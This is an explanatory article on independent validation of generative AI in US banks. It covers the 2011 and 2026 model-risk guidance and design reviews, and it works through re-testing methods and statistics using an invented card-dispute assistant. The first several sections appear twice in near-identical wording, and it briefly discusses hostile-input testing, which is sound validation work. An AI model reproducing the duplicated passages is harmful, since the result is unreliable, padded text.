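# Effective challenge in independent review of generative AI: re-running tests with fresh samples and stress scenarios

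## What effective challenge is, and why generative systems make it harder

Effective challenge, a term from United States bank supervision, means critical analysis of a model by objective experts who have the skill to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and the standing to get the model changed. Banks rely on models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and which payments look like fraud, and a model that errs steadily in one direction can lose a lot of money before anyone traces the loss to it. Banks have lately added language models, which write text in reply to text, so people who used to review loan models now have to judge systems whose output is a paragraph of advice. Much of what they know still applies. Most of the difficulty is in testing, where reviewers must work out how to repeat a test when the answers change from run to run and how to grade an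 answer that could be correctly worded in many ways.

Independent review addresses model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, defined this as the potential for harm when people act on model outputs that are incorrect or misused. A model can therefore cause harm through misuse even when it has no errors. For example, a house-price model fitted to suburban homes may be accurate in the suburbs but cause heavy losses for a lender who applies it to farmland.

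The developer is the team or company that built or configured the system and first tested it. The validator is a person or team that reviews it independently of the developer. The business unit that uses the model owns it and is responsible for its performance. Internal audit checks that the validation took place, that competent people with no stake in the result carried it out, and that the bank acted on the findings, but it does not repeat the validator's tests. Under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full 2011 text as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, audit staff who help with validations should take no part in assessing the bank's overall framework for model risk.

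### The 2011 guidance and its three conditions

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. Its guiding principle is effective challenge, which it ties to incentives, competence and influence.

Incentives concern what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason not to find problems. The FDIC text recommends separating challenge from development and rewarding reviewers for the quality of their criticism. It treats independence as a means of getting reviewers' incentives right, to be judged more by what reviewers do than by where they sit on an organisation chart. Competence means technical knowledge and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence means that somebody has to act on the findings, and it comes from explicit authority,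 rank and the backing of senior management. According to the supervisors, a practical sign of influence is a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of a model, because of a validation. If a validation team has never got anything changed, either the developers' work has needed no changes or the team lacks influence.

The 2011 text gives a good reason not to leave effective challenge to the people who use the model every day. Users do challenge models, but they concentrate on the parts that affect their own results and seldom complain about errors in their favour. For example, a call-centre manager whose costs fall after a chatbot is introduced has little reason to ask how many of its answers were wrong.

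Under the guidance, validation also had to cover the soundness of the design, continuing checks after launch, and the comparison of outputs with what later happened. Validators were to change inputs slightly to see whether the output moved more than it should (sensitivity analysis), and to try extreme values to find where the model stopped working (stress testing). Banks were to review each model at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

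### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They kept effective challenge almost unchanged. They now ask for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing to bring about change. These are close to the three requirements in the 2011 guidance, except that independence replaces incentives.

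The agencies narrowed the definition of a model. It used to cover any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It now covers only "complex" methods of that sort, and expressly excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk from adverse consequences in general to adverse financial consequences. That could matter for a customer-facing system, because bad advice can lose a customer money even if the bank never pays for it. The fixed annual review no longer applies, and the timing and frequency of validation now vary with the model.

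The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they added in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So a bank can depart from the guidance without penalty if its own approach manages model risk well.

In footnote 3, the agencies call generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own, such as issuing a refund) novel and rapidly evolving, and exclude both from the guidance. The guidance still covers older statistical models and other AI models. For anything it excludes, the agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls.

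### A poor fit removed, or a gap left open

Opinion on the exclusion is roughly split between those who think the old framework never suited these systems and those who wanted a replacement. In her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, argued that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-changing technology may require a different approach. Rob Nichols, president of the banks' trade association, agreed. He complained in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that supervisors had often evaluated AI under guidance that predated generative systems, and that the resulting uncertainty had hurt banks' ability to innovate.

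The wording of the guidance gives the bankers some support, since both the 2011 and the 2026 definitions require a quantitative output and a chatbot produces prose. In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Kelly, a consultant and former senior regulator, similarly notes that generative AI produces content where a model produces estimates, which has led people to view it as a software application. But Kelly draws a different conclusion from the bankers and still wants to carry over the testing habits of model risk management: checking the input information, checking reliability, and deliberately trying to make the system fail. The 2011 supervisors took a similar position, putting qualitative approaches outside their definition of a model but still asking banks to subject them to a rigorous control process.

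Critics of the exclusion mostly grant that the fit was poor. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, one of two opinion articles on the subject in the trade newspaper *American Banker*, approves of the removal but objects to the gap it leaves, since examiners will still ask a bank what its effective challenge consists of. The other, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), calls validation "nearly impossible" to complete before launch because vendors keep updating these systems, the inputs shift and staff find new uses for them. This seems to me too strong as a general claim if it means that testing before launch is pointless.

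## What effective challenge is, and why generative systems make it harder

Effective challenge is a term from United States bank supervision. It means critical analysis of a model by objective experts who have the skill to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and the standing to get the model changed. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and which payments look like fraud, and a model that consistently errs in one direction can lose a lot of money before anyone traces the loss to it. Banks have lately added language models, which write text in reply to text, so people who used to review loan models now have to judge systems whose output is a paragraph of advice. Much of what they know still applies, and the difficulty is mostly in testing, because they have to repeat tests when the answers change from run to run and grade answers that could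 be correct in many different wordings.

Independent review is meant to guard against model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defines this as the potential for harm when people act on model outputs that are incorrect or misused. Misuse counts as much as error. A house-price model fitted to suburban homes may be accurate in the suburbs but cause large losses for a lender who applies it to farmland, even if the arithmetic is correct.

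Several parties share the work. The developer is the team or company that built or configured the system and first tested it. The validator is the person or team that reviews it independently. The business unit that uses the model owns it and answers for its performance. Internal audit checks that the validation took place, that competent people with no stake in the result carried it out, and that the bank acted on the findings, but it does not repeat the validator's tests. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the full 2011 text, which the agency adopted in 2017), audit staff who perform validation work should not help assess the bank's overall framework for model risk.

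### The 2011 guidance and its three conditions

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. They made effective challenge a guiding principle and wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Incentives are what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to find nothing. In the FDIC version, the supervisors recommended separating challenge from development and tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. They saw independence as a way to give reviewers the right incentives, and wanted banks to judge it by actions and outcomes, with separate reporting lines supporting it. Competence means technical knowledge and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority,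 rank and the backing of senior management. One practical sign of influence, according to the supervisors, is a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of a model, because of a validation.

Effective challenge should not be left to the people who use the model every day. As the supervisors pointed out in 2011, users do challenge models, but they concentrate on the parts that affect their own results and are less likely to question an outcome that favours them. For example, a call-centre manager whose costs fall after a chatbot is introduced has little reason to ask how many of its answers were wrong.

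Under SR 11-7, validators were to assess whether a model's design was sound, keep checking the model after launch, and compare its outputs with what later happened. They could change inputs slightly to see whether the output moved more than it should (sensitivity analysis), or try extreme values to find where the model stopped working (stress testing). Banks were to review each model at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were resolved.

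### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The requirements for effective challenge are almost unchanged. The agencies now ask for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing to bring about change. The main difference from the 2011 list is that independence replaces incentives.

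The definitions of a model and of model risk are now narrower. A model used to be any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies now limit the term to "complex" methods of this kind, and they expressly exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. Model risk used to cover adverse consequences in general and now covers only adverse financial consequences. That could matter for a customer-facing system, because a customer who misses a deadline on bad advice is harmed even if the bank loses no money. The agencies also dropped the fixed annual review, so the timing and frequency of validation now vary with the model.

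The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore depart from the guidance without penalty if its alternative is sound.

In footnote 3, the agencies call generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as issuing a refund) novel and rapidly evolving, and exclude both from the guidance. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI model. For anything it doesn't cover, the agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls.

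### A poor fit removed, or a gap left open

Opinion on the exclusion divides roughly between people who think the old framework never suited these systems and people who wanted a replacement. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, argued in her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-changing technology may require a different approach. The American Bankers Association agreed. Its president, Rob Nichols, complained in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that supervisors had often evaluated AI under guidance that predated generative AI, and that the resulting uncertainty had hurt banks' ability to innovate.

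The wording of the guidance gives them some support, since both the 2011 and the 2026 definitions of a model require a quantitative output, and a chatbot produces prose. Kelly, a consultant and former senior regulator, also notes in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* that generative AI produces content rather than the estimates a model produces, which has led people to view it as a software application. Kelly still wants to carry over the testing habits of model risk management: checking the input information, checking reliability, and deliberately trying to make the system fail. Similarly, the supervisors of 2011 excluded qualitative approaches from their definition of a model but still asked banks to subject them to a rigorous control process.

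Critics of the exclusion mostly grant that the framework was a poor fit. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade press, argues that the agencies were right to remove the framework but took a risk in not replacing it, since examiners will still ask banks what their effective challenge consists of. A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), makes the more sweeping claim that traditional validation before launch is "nearly impossible" for generative AI tools because vendors keep updating them, the inputs shift and staff find new uses.

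That claim conflates certifying every future version of a system in advance, which nobody can do, with validating a single version. A validator can freeze one version, test it, report the result for that version, and test again when the vendor changes something. The article is right that such a result quickly becomes outdated.

The gap looks real but smaller than the stronger complaints suggest. Supervisors can still act on unsafe practice, and banks are still responsible for their controls, but banks have lost a default method. A bank that reviewed its loan models under SR 11-7 knew roughly what a validation report should contain. For its chatbot, it now has to work that out and defend the answer. In *The Fed Just Told You the Price of the Light Touch*, Meghji, a former Chief Innovation Officer of the FDIC who now heads the company Frontier Foundry, advises banks to put their high-risk AI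 systems through the existing model risk programme and to write down where it fits poorly: outputs that vary, models the bank did not train, and updates the vendor makes without asking. Meghji still describes this as extending SR 11-7, which the agencies had by then withdrawn.

Examiners have begun looking at banks' use of AI without waiting for a new framework. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

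### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The fullest federal document so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence and follows an executive order from earlier in the autumn. It covers systems of any capability, including simple customer-service chatbots.

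The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest. It has sixteen components, including testing and independent challenge. Its overarching idea is that controls could grow stricter as the consequences of failure grow. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to those consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners are not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, because it adds to operational, compliance and credit risks that banks already manage.

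On model risk, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that certain principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the stakes, the speed at which the system changes, and the variability of its outputs. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The framework uses "may" throughout and sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A prudent bank will probably still read the framework closely, since it lists what an examiner may have in mind.

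In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revised guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. There was no sign of it by early December 2026. A separate consultation on managing the risks of outside suppliers is open, and on 13 November the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced more time for comments.

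CRA also finds that countries are diverging on the subject. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, sets five principles, including independent validation, for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so a system that writes text can fall within it. Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, whereas the American agencies excluded the newest kind of AI from theirs.

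### What a generative system is made of

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually at random but favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Suppose a bank gives its customers 60 days to dispute a charge, and that after the words "You have" the model assigns a 97% chance to "60" and 3% to "90". If the software samples in those proportions, about three customers in a hundred will read the wrong deadline, but a tester who asks once will most likely see the right one.

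The language model is only one part of the system a customer uses. The developer also writes plain-language instructions that precede every conversation, such as to discuss only card disputes and never promise a refund. Many systems also use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents for passages related to the customer's question and adds them to the model's input. Filters may block certain answers, and tools may let the system look up a transaction. A validator has to review all these parts together as one system. Even an excellent language model will write a fluent, courteous reply that is wrong if it receives last year's policy document. Editing one sentence of the instructions can change thousands of answers without any change to the code.

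Reviewers trained on loan models may find generative systems harder to check because no later outcome shows whether an answer was right. When a credit model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, the bank can count the defaults a year or two later. A question about a disputed charge has many acceptable answers, which vary in length and tone, and some unacceptable ones that look very similar. A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another language model, has to decide which is which, so any score measures the grader's standards as well as the system's behaviour.

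Sensitivity analysis poses a similar difficulty. A validator can raise an interest rate by a quarter of a point and see how a valuation changes, but text has no comparable unit of change. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence's wording but reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve the meaning. The validator has to choose the variations by judgement and then argue that they should have produced the same answer.

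Vendors also do not usually disclose their models' training data and algorithms, which in Kelly's view makes it very difficult for a bank to validate such products effectively. Older vendor software posed a similar problem. Under the FDIC version of the 2011 guidance, a bank that cannot see the code may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on comparison with other models. With generative systems, banks normally lack this access. A validator can still question the design, but much of the evidence has to come from prompting the system and grading its answers.

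### An invented example, and what its score means

The following example and its numbers are invented. A bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about disputed card charges, including whether a charge qualifies, how long the customer has to dispute it, and which documents to send. The assistant combines a language model with the bank's instructions and passages retrieved from its policies. The bank expects it to handle 200,000 conversations a month and requires at least 90% of its answers to be acceptable before launch. The developer ran 400 test questions, and the grader accepted 376 of the answers, or 94.0%. The developer found no critical errors, meaning errors so serious that even one matters, whatever the average. An example of a critical error would be telling a customer with a valid claim that it is too late to dispute the charge.

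Four hundred questions are a sample, and another 400 would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval expresses how different. It is the range of true values that a test result is compatible with, here at the 95% level. The usual calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate through the luck of the draw:

√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0119, or about 1.2 percentage points.

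In repeated samples, about 95% of scores land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Multiplying 1.2 points by 1.96 gives 2.3 points, so the interval runs from 91.7% to 96.3%. The "95%" means that if many developers each drew a sample and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The whole interval lies above the bank's bar of 90%. A smaller test with the same score might not have shown that the system passes. With 94 acceptable answers out of 100, the interval runs from 89.3% to 98.7%, which includes rates below the bar. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. The total number of conversations hardly affects precision, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for 200,000 conversations as for two million.

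Counting one answer per conversation, a 6% failure rate means 12,000 unacceptable answers a month, with an interval from about 7,000 to 17,000. Whether a bank should accept that depends on what the bad answers contain, which the failure rate doesn't measure. Finding no critical errors in 400 answers also doesn't prove that no customer will ever get a dangerous one. The formula above gives an interval of zero width when the count is zero, so rare errors need a different calculation.

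The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the questions are a random sample of what customers will ask, that each is independent of the others, and that the grader marked them correctly. If the 400 questions were easier than real ones, the interval would still be 91.7 to 96.3, but it wouldn't reflect performance on real questions. The result would be similarly misleading if the grader were lenient or if the developer had adjusted the instructions until the system did well on these particular questions.

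### Four ways of testing again

Each of those doubts needs a different test. The four tests in the table below resemble those used in older model validation, where reviewers held data back from the developer, changed the inputs slightly and tried extreme values. The "hostile input" in the third row is text that someone writes or plants to make the system break its rules or give a wrong answer.

| Re-test | What it can show | How it differs from the developer's testing |
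|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Whether the reported score is real: whether the same questions and settings give a similar result, and whether the grading holds up | The questions stay the same; a different person runs them and checks the marks |
| Fresh sample | Whether the score holds for questions that could not have influenced the design | The validator draws new cases after the developer has frozen the system |
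| Rewording or hostile input | Whether answers stay the same when only the wording changes, and whether the rules survive someone trying to break them | The developer typically asks each question once, in one wording, and in good faith |
| Stress scenario | How the system behaves in a particular rare or difficult situation, and whether it makes critical errors there | The validator picks cases for the damage a failure would do, so the result is no estimate of the everyday error rate |

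Reproduction should come first. If the validator cannot get close to 376 out of 400 with the developer's own questions, a lower score on new questions could mean either that the new questions are harder or that the original figure was never right. Even an exact match is weak evidence of how well the assistant serves customers, since a flawed set of questions produces the same inflated score whoever runs it. The fresh sample is the only one of the four tests that estimates how often real customers would get an acceptable answer, and the validator should compute a confidence interval for it, as the developer did for the original score. The validator should report results from hostile inputs and stress scenarios separately. If the validator writes 50 unusually nasty cases and the assistant fails on 10, those failures matter, but averaging them into the 94% would produce a number that describes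 no group of customers.

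## Questioning the design: does the system suit its purpose?

Before running any of these tests, a validator reviews the system's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and methods suit its stated purpose. For a loan model, theory supplies much of the answer. Economists expect heavily indebted borrowers to default more often, so a model that scored them as safer would look wrong even before testing. No theory predicts what a language model will write to a customer who asks about a cancelled concert. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* also points out that the older methods assumed the same inputs give a stable, repeatable output.

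The Federal Reserve accepted in its 2026 guidance that evaluating a model's theory is not always practical, and that validators may do better to compare the model with others or measure how well people can interpret it. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the advice suits it. A reviewer can also work out some consequences of a design without running the system. For example, an answer can't take account of a document that never reaches the language model, and a system with no refund tool can't issue a refund.

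### The Wells Fargo reviews and later frameworks

Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues set out six design reviews in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025). They work at Wells Fargo but wrote in their own name, and they built on the 2011 guidance, which was still in force then.

1. **Literature review:** what researchers already know about the base model's abilities and weaknesses, and why the developer chose it.
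2. **Data quality:** whether the data expose private information, whether the samples represent the population, and whether people labelled the examples consistently.
3. **Model specification:** the reasons for the instructions, any further training and the sampling settings, and whether the bank's documents fit within the amount of text the model can take in at once.
4. **Explainability:** whether a validator can trace the facts in an answer to their source.
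5. **Fairness:** whether outputs disadvantage people by sex, age or race.
6. **Benchmarking:** whether another model, or a simpler method, would do the job.

The fourth and fifth reviews are the least developed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than one answer at a time, needs considerable research. They also think it virtually impossible to remove bias from a base model's training data, so in practice the fairness review relies on testing and filtering outputs. The list has no separate review of retrieval, and they don't test whether the retrieved passages were relevant until they assess performance.

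Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues at the consulting firm Prometeia fill that gap in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which does not cite the Wells Fargo paper. Their design review covers retrieval and how a case is passed to a person. iason's *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), a summary of an Alan Turing Institute paper, adds a reason for asking developers to justify so much. Many important design decisions in these systems are rules of thumb with little theory behind them. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* proposes measurable proxies for explainability, such as how much answers vary between prompts and how often they agree with human judgement.

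These papers extend the six reviews more than they dispute them. The sharper disagreement is over whether banks should validate such systems at all. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net commentary, the head of AI at a large global bank says of Microsoft's assistant Copilot, "You cannot validate a foundation model" (the general-purpose model underneath). Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agrees that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but wants banks to validate the system and each application built on it before launch. Sharma's paper, *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, reports a pilot that cut the rate of hallucinations (plausible but false statements) from 14.2% to 3.1%. Outsiders can't assess the testing behind Sharma's call for validation before launch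 because it remains confidential.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Nobody can validate a base model for every possible use, but a bank that plans to use one for card disputes only has to find out whether it suits that purpose.

### The design choices in order

The table applies this to the invented card-dispute assistant.

| Design choice | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of trouble |
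|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | What may the assistant answer, and what happens to everything else? | A written scope, compared with a month of real enquiries | The scope says only "answers questions about cards" |
| Base model | Why this model? | Results for at least one cheaper alternative on the bank's own questions | The only reason is a rank on a public leaderboard |
| Instructions | What is each sentence for? | A version history, with test results before and after each change | Two sentences conflict, or nobody remembers why one is there |
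| Retrieval | Can everything a correct answer needs reach the model? | For a sample of rules, the passages needed beside the passages fetched | Rules depend on documents the system can't see or doesn't fetch |
| Sampling settings | How much variation does the purpose need? | Repeated answers to the same questions at several settings | The developer kept the vendor's default without a reason |
| Filters | What does each filter miss, and what does it block wrongly? | Counts of both mistakes on labelled examples | The developer reports only that a filter exists |
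| Human checks | Can the reviewer find the errors in the time available? | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds |

**Purpose, base model and instructions.** Payzun and colleagues judge a design by whether it suits its purpose rather than by how advanced its model is, and note that a smaller model may suit a narrow task. The validator also needs to know how the developer enforces each limit. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest locking the software so that it performs only the approved task, which is much stronger than instructing the model to stay on the subject or never to promise a refund. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, warned that language models handle negative commands badly, and that a bank's instructions can conflict with hidden ones from the vendor. Newer models may well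 follow negative commands better, but the validator should ask for evidence that the model under review does.

**Retrieval.** Most retrieval systems convert every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They convert the customer's question in the same way and fetch the passages whose embeddings are most similar to it. The card-dispute assistant fetches three passages.

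Suppose the 60-day limit normally runs from the date of the charge, and the main policy, a help page and the cardholder agreement all contain this rule. A fourth document covers purchases for later delivery, where the 60 days run from the date the goods or event were due. A customer pays in January for a concert in June, and the organiser cancels. In June, the customer asks how long they have to dispute a charge from January. The three passages closest to that question all contain the general rule, so they fill all three places. The assistant wrongly tells the customer it is too late, which is a critical error. The fourth document might have ranked higher if the customer had mentioned the concert, but the bank can't rely on customers to include such details.

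The validator can predict this failure from the number of passages fetched and the location of the exceptions, without asking the assistant anything. Published tests show similar failures. In *CA-RAG* (2026), standard retrieval often found a general policy on sharing data but missed the safeguards that applied to transfers to third parties. Telling the model which clauses to include improved the phrasing but did not reliably recover clauses that the retrieved passages didn't support. An instruction such as "always mention exceptions" would therefore be a weak remedy for the bank. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports 396 rule checks on 11 loan applications. When the checker lacked information, it was mainly because a rule referred to a document it couldn't open.

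An answer may not show that a document is missing from the collection. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) found that when the right document was absent, the system often retrieved a related but outdated one, which could lead to a confident wrong answer. *AuditKIT* (2026) offers a useful check of whether the system retrieved a complete set of evidence and kept it in the text that the model finally received.

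Three passages may be enough. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a test on confidentiality agreements, scores levelled off at three passages when a language model chose them. Choosing passages by legal intent also worked better than choosing them by similarity of meaning in nearly all settings. So the validator should ask how the system chooses its passages as well as how many it fetches.

**Sampling settings.** The main setting is temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely words. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the earlier example the model gave "60" a 97% chance and "90" a 3% chance. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of the wrong number to

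0.03² ÷ (0.97² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. For factual answers, a low temperature is usually a sensible choice. It does nothing for the concert customer, though, because there the likeliest answer is the wrong one, and a lower temperature only makes the assistant give it more consistently.

**Filters.** Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe input filters, which block harmful requests, and output filters, which are often additional models that look for toxic or invented content. Payzun and colleagues want evidence that filters keep working under realistic and hostile conditions. A validator should also ask what a filter compares an answer with. A common kind checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer. This filter would approve "you are too late", because all three passages support it.

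**Human checks.** Sharma calls human review "the single most important control" against problems such as hallucination. Breeden calls reliance on it one of the great fallacies of the field, citing research on attention which found that people who watch for rare errors detect fewer as time passes, that airport screeners are more likely to miss rare targets, and that users of automated systems come to trust them too much. Most of this evidence comes from outside banking, so it is uncertain how much it applies to a particular team, but the bank can test this by planting errors. At one minute each, reading all 200,000 conversations would take over 3,300 hours a month, roughly the work of 21 full-time staff, so the bank will probably check only a sample, after customers have read the answers. Breeden instead suggests using a second language model to compare messages with a list of specific statements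 written by people and pass doubtful messages to a human.

### Comparing the system with something simpler

A generative system should be better than a simpler tool by enough to justify its extra risks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the example of summaries. If software that copies out the key sentences works well enough, the developer needs a reason to use a model that writes new ones. For card disputes, the obvious alternative is a search tool that shows the customer the relevant policy passage without generating any text.

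Suppose the validator gives the search tool the developer's 400 questions and the grader accepts 352 results, or 88%, against 376 for the assistant. The useful comparison is question by question:

| | Search tool acceptable | Search tool unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant acceptable** | 340 | 36 |
| **Assistant unacceptable** | 12 | 12 |

The assistant leads by 36 − 12 = 24 questions, or 6 percentage points. Questions on which both succeed or both fail don't separate the two, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the other 48. The standard error of the difference is

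√(36 + 12 − 24² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.017,

which gives a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 9.3 points. If the questions are representative, the assistant gives roughly 12,000 more acceptable answers a month. That is a real benefit, but the validator should also compare the failures. When the search tool fails, it typically shows a passage that doesn't help, and the customer can often see that. The assistant can fail by telling someone in fluent prose to give up a valid claim. The search tool would miss the concert exception too, but it wouldn't apply the rule to the customer's case. The 12 questions that only the search tool got right deserve a close reading, since they show what the bank loses by having a model write the answer.

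A simpler alternative used for comparison can also serve as a fallback. Breeden wants banks to keep one ready, running on a very small share of the work, because a bank with no fallback will be reluctant to switch off a malfunctioning system. iason's *GenAI Model Risk Management and Governance in Financial Services* (2026), a summary of a second Turing Institute report, describes a firm that had no comparable alternative and relied instead on qualitative evaluation and oversight from several departments.

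### Removing and replacing parts

A component test changes one part of the system and holds the rest constant, to check whether that part works as the developer says. Payzun and colleagues suggest rerunning tasks with retrieval switched off, with a fixed set of passages, or with another version of the model. The remedy depends on which part is at fault, since a better model won't help if the system doesn't retrieve the right document.

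The simplest way to test whether a system needs a component is to run it without that component. In *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026), faithfulness (the degree to which the source documents support an answer) was 0.007 without retrieval and above 0.97 with it, across 84 questions. The paper treats this as its strongest evidence that retrieval contributes to the results. The gap may partly reflect the measure, because an answer written without the documents is unlikely to match them. A validator should therefore also compare how many answers were correct with and without retrieval. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026) planned a run without retrieval but completed only 63 of 96 trial calls and never ran the final test. The paper concedes that, without this baseline, it cannot establish that retrieval is necessary.

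The validator learns more by supplying the right document by hand. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests a model on the same question from memory, with the correct document supplied, and with retrieval. If the model succeeds with the document but fails with retrieval, the search is at fault. If it fails even with the document, better search can't help. In one case, a model was given a 2023 provision and still named a superseded law from 1969. For the concert question, the validator would add the fourth document by hand and check whether the assistant gives the right deadline.

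Replacing one part of a system, such as its retrieval method, can affect the answers a great deal or hardly at all, so a developer who reports better retrieval has not yet shown better answers. In *Select-And-Extract* (2026), one language model scored from 33% to 75% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, depending on the retrieval method. *Transaction Foundation Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Financial Transaction Data* (2026) compared a specialised search method with a general one. The specialised method put a correct document first 76% of the time, against 70% for the general one, but the share of correct answers rose only from 66% to 67%.

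Removing one part at a time can also mislead when two parts do the same job. If an instruction and a filter both prevent promises of refunds, deleting just one may change nothing, and a validator who tests each separately could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The validator has to remove both, in a test environment, to see what they prevent together.

### When the model comes from a vendor

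With a bought-in model the validator may have only an interface, which accepts text and returns text. That still permits a good deal of measurement. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, fix the prompt and settings, run the same task many times in separate sessions, group answers that mean the same thing, and count them. They can then measure change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of proportions. Suppose 100 runs in March give "60 days" 97 times and "90 days" 3 times, and 100 runs in June give 80 and 20. The distance is

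½ × (|0.97 − 0.80| + |0.03 − 0.20|) = 0.17,

on a scale from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap with 100 runs each. If the bank has changed nothing on its side, the vendor probably has.

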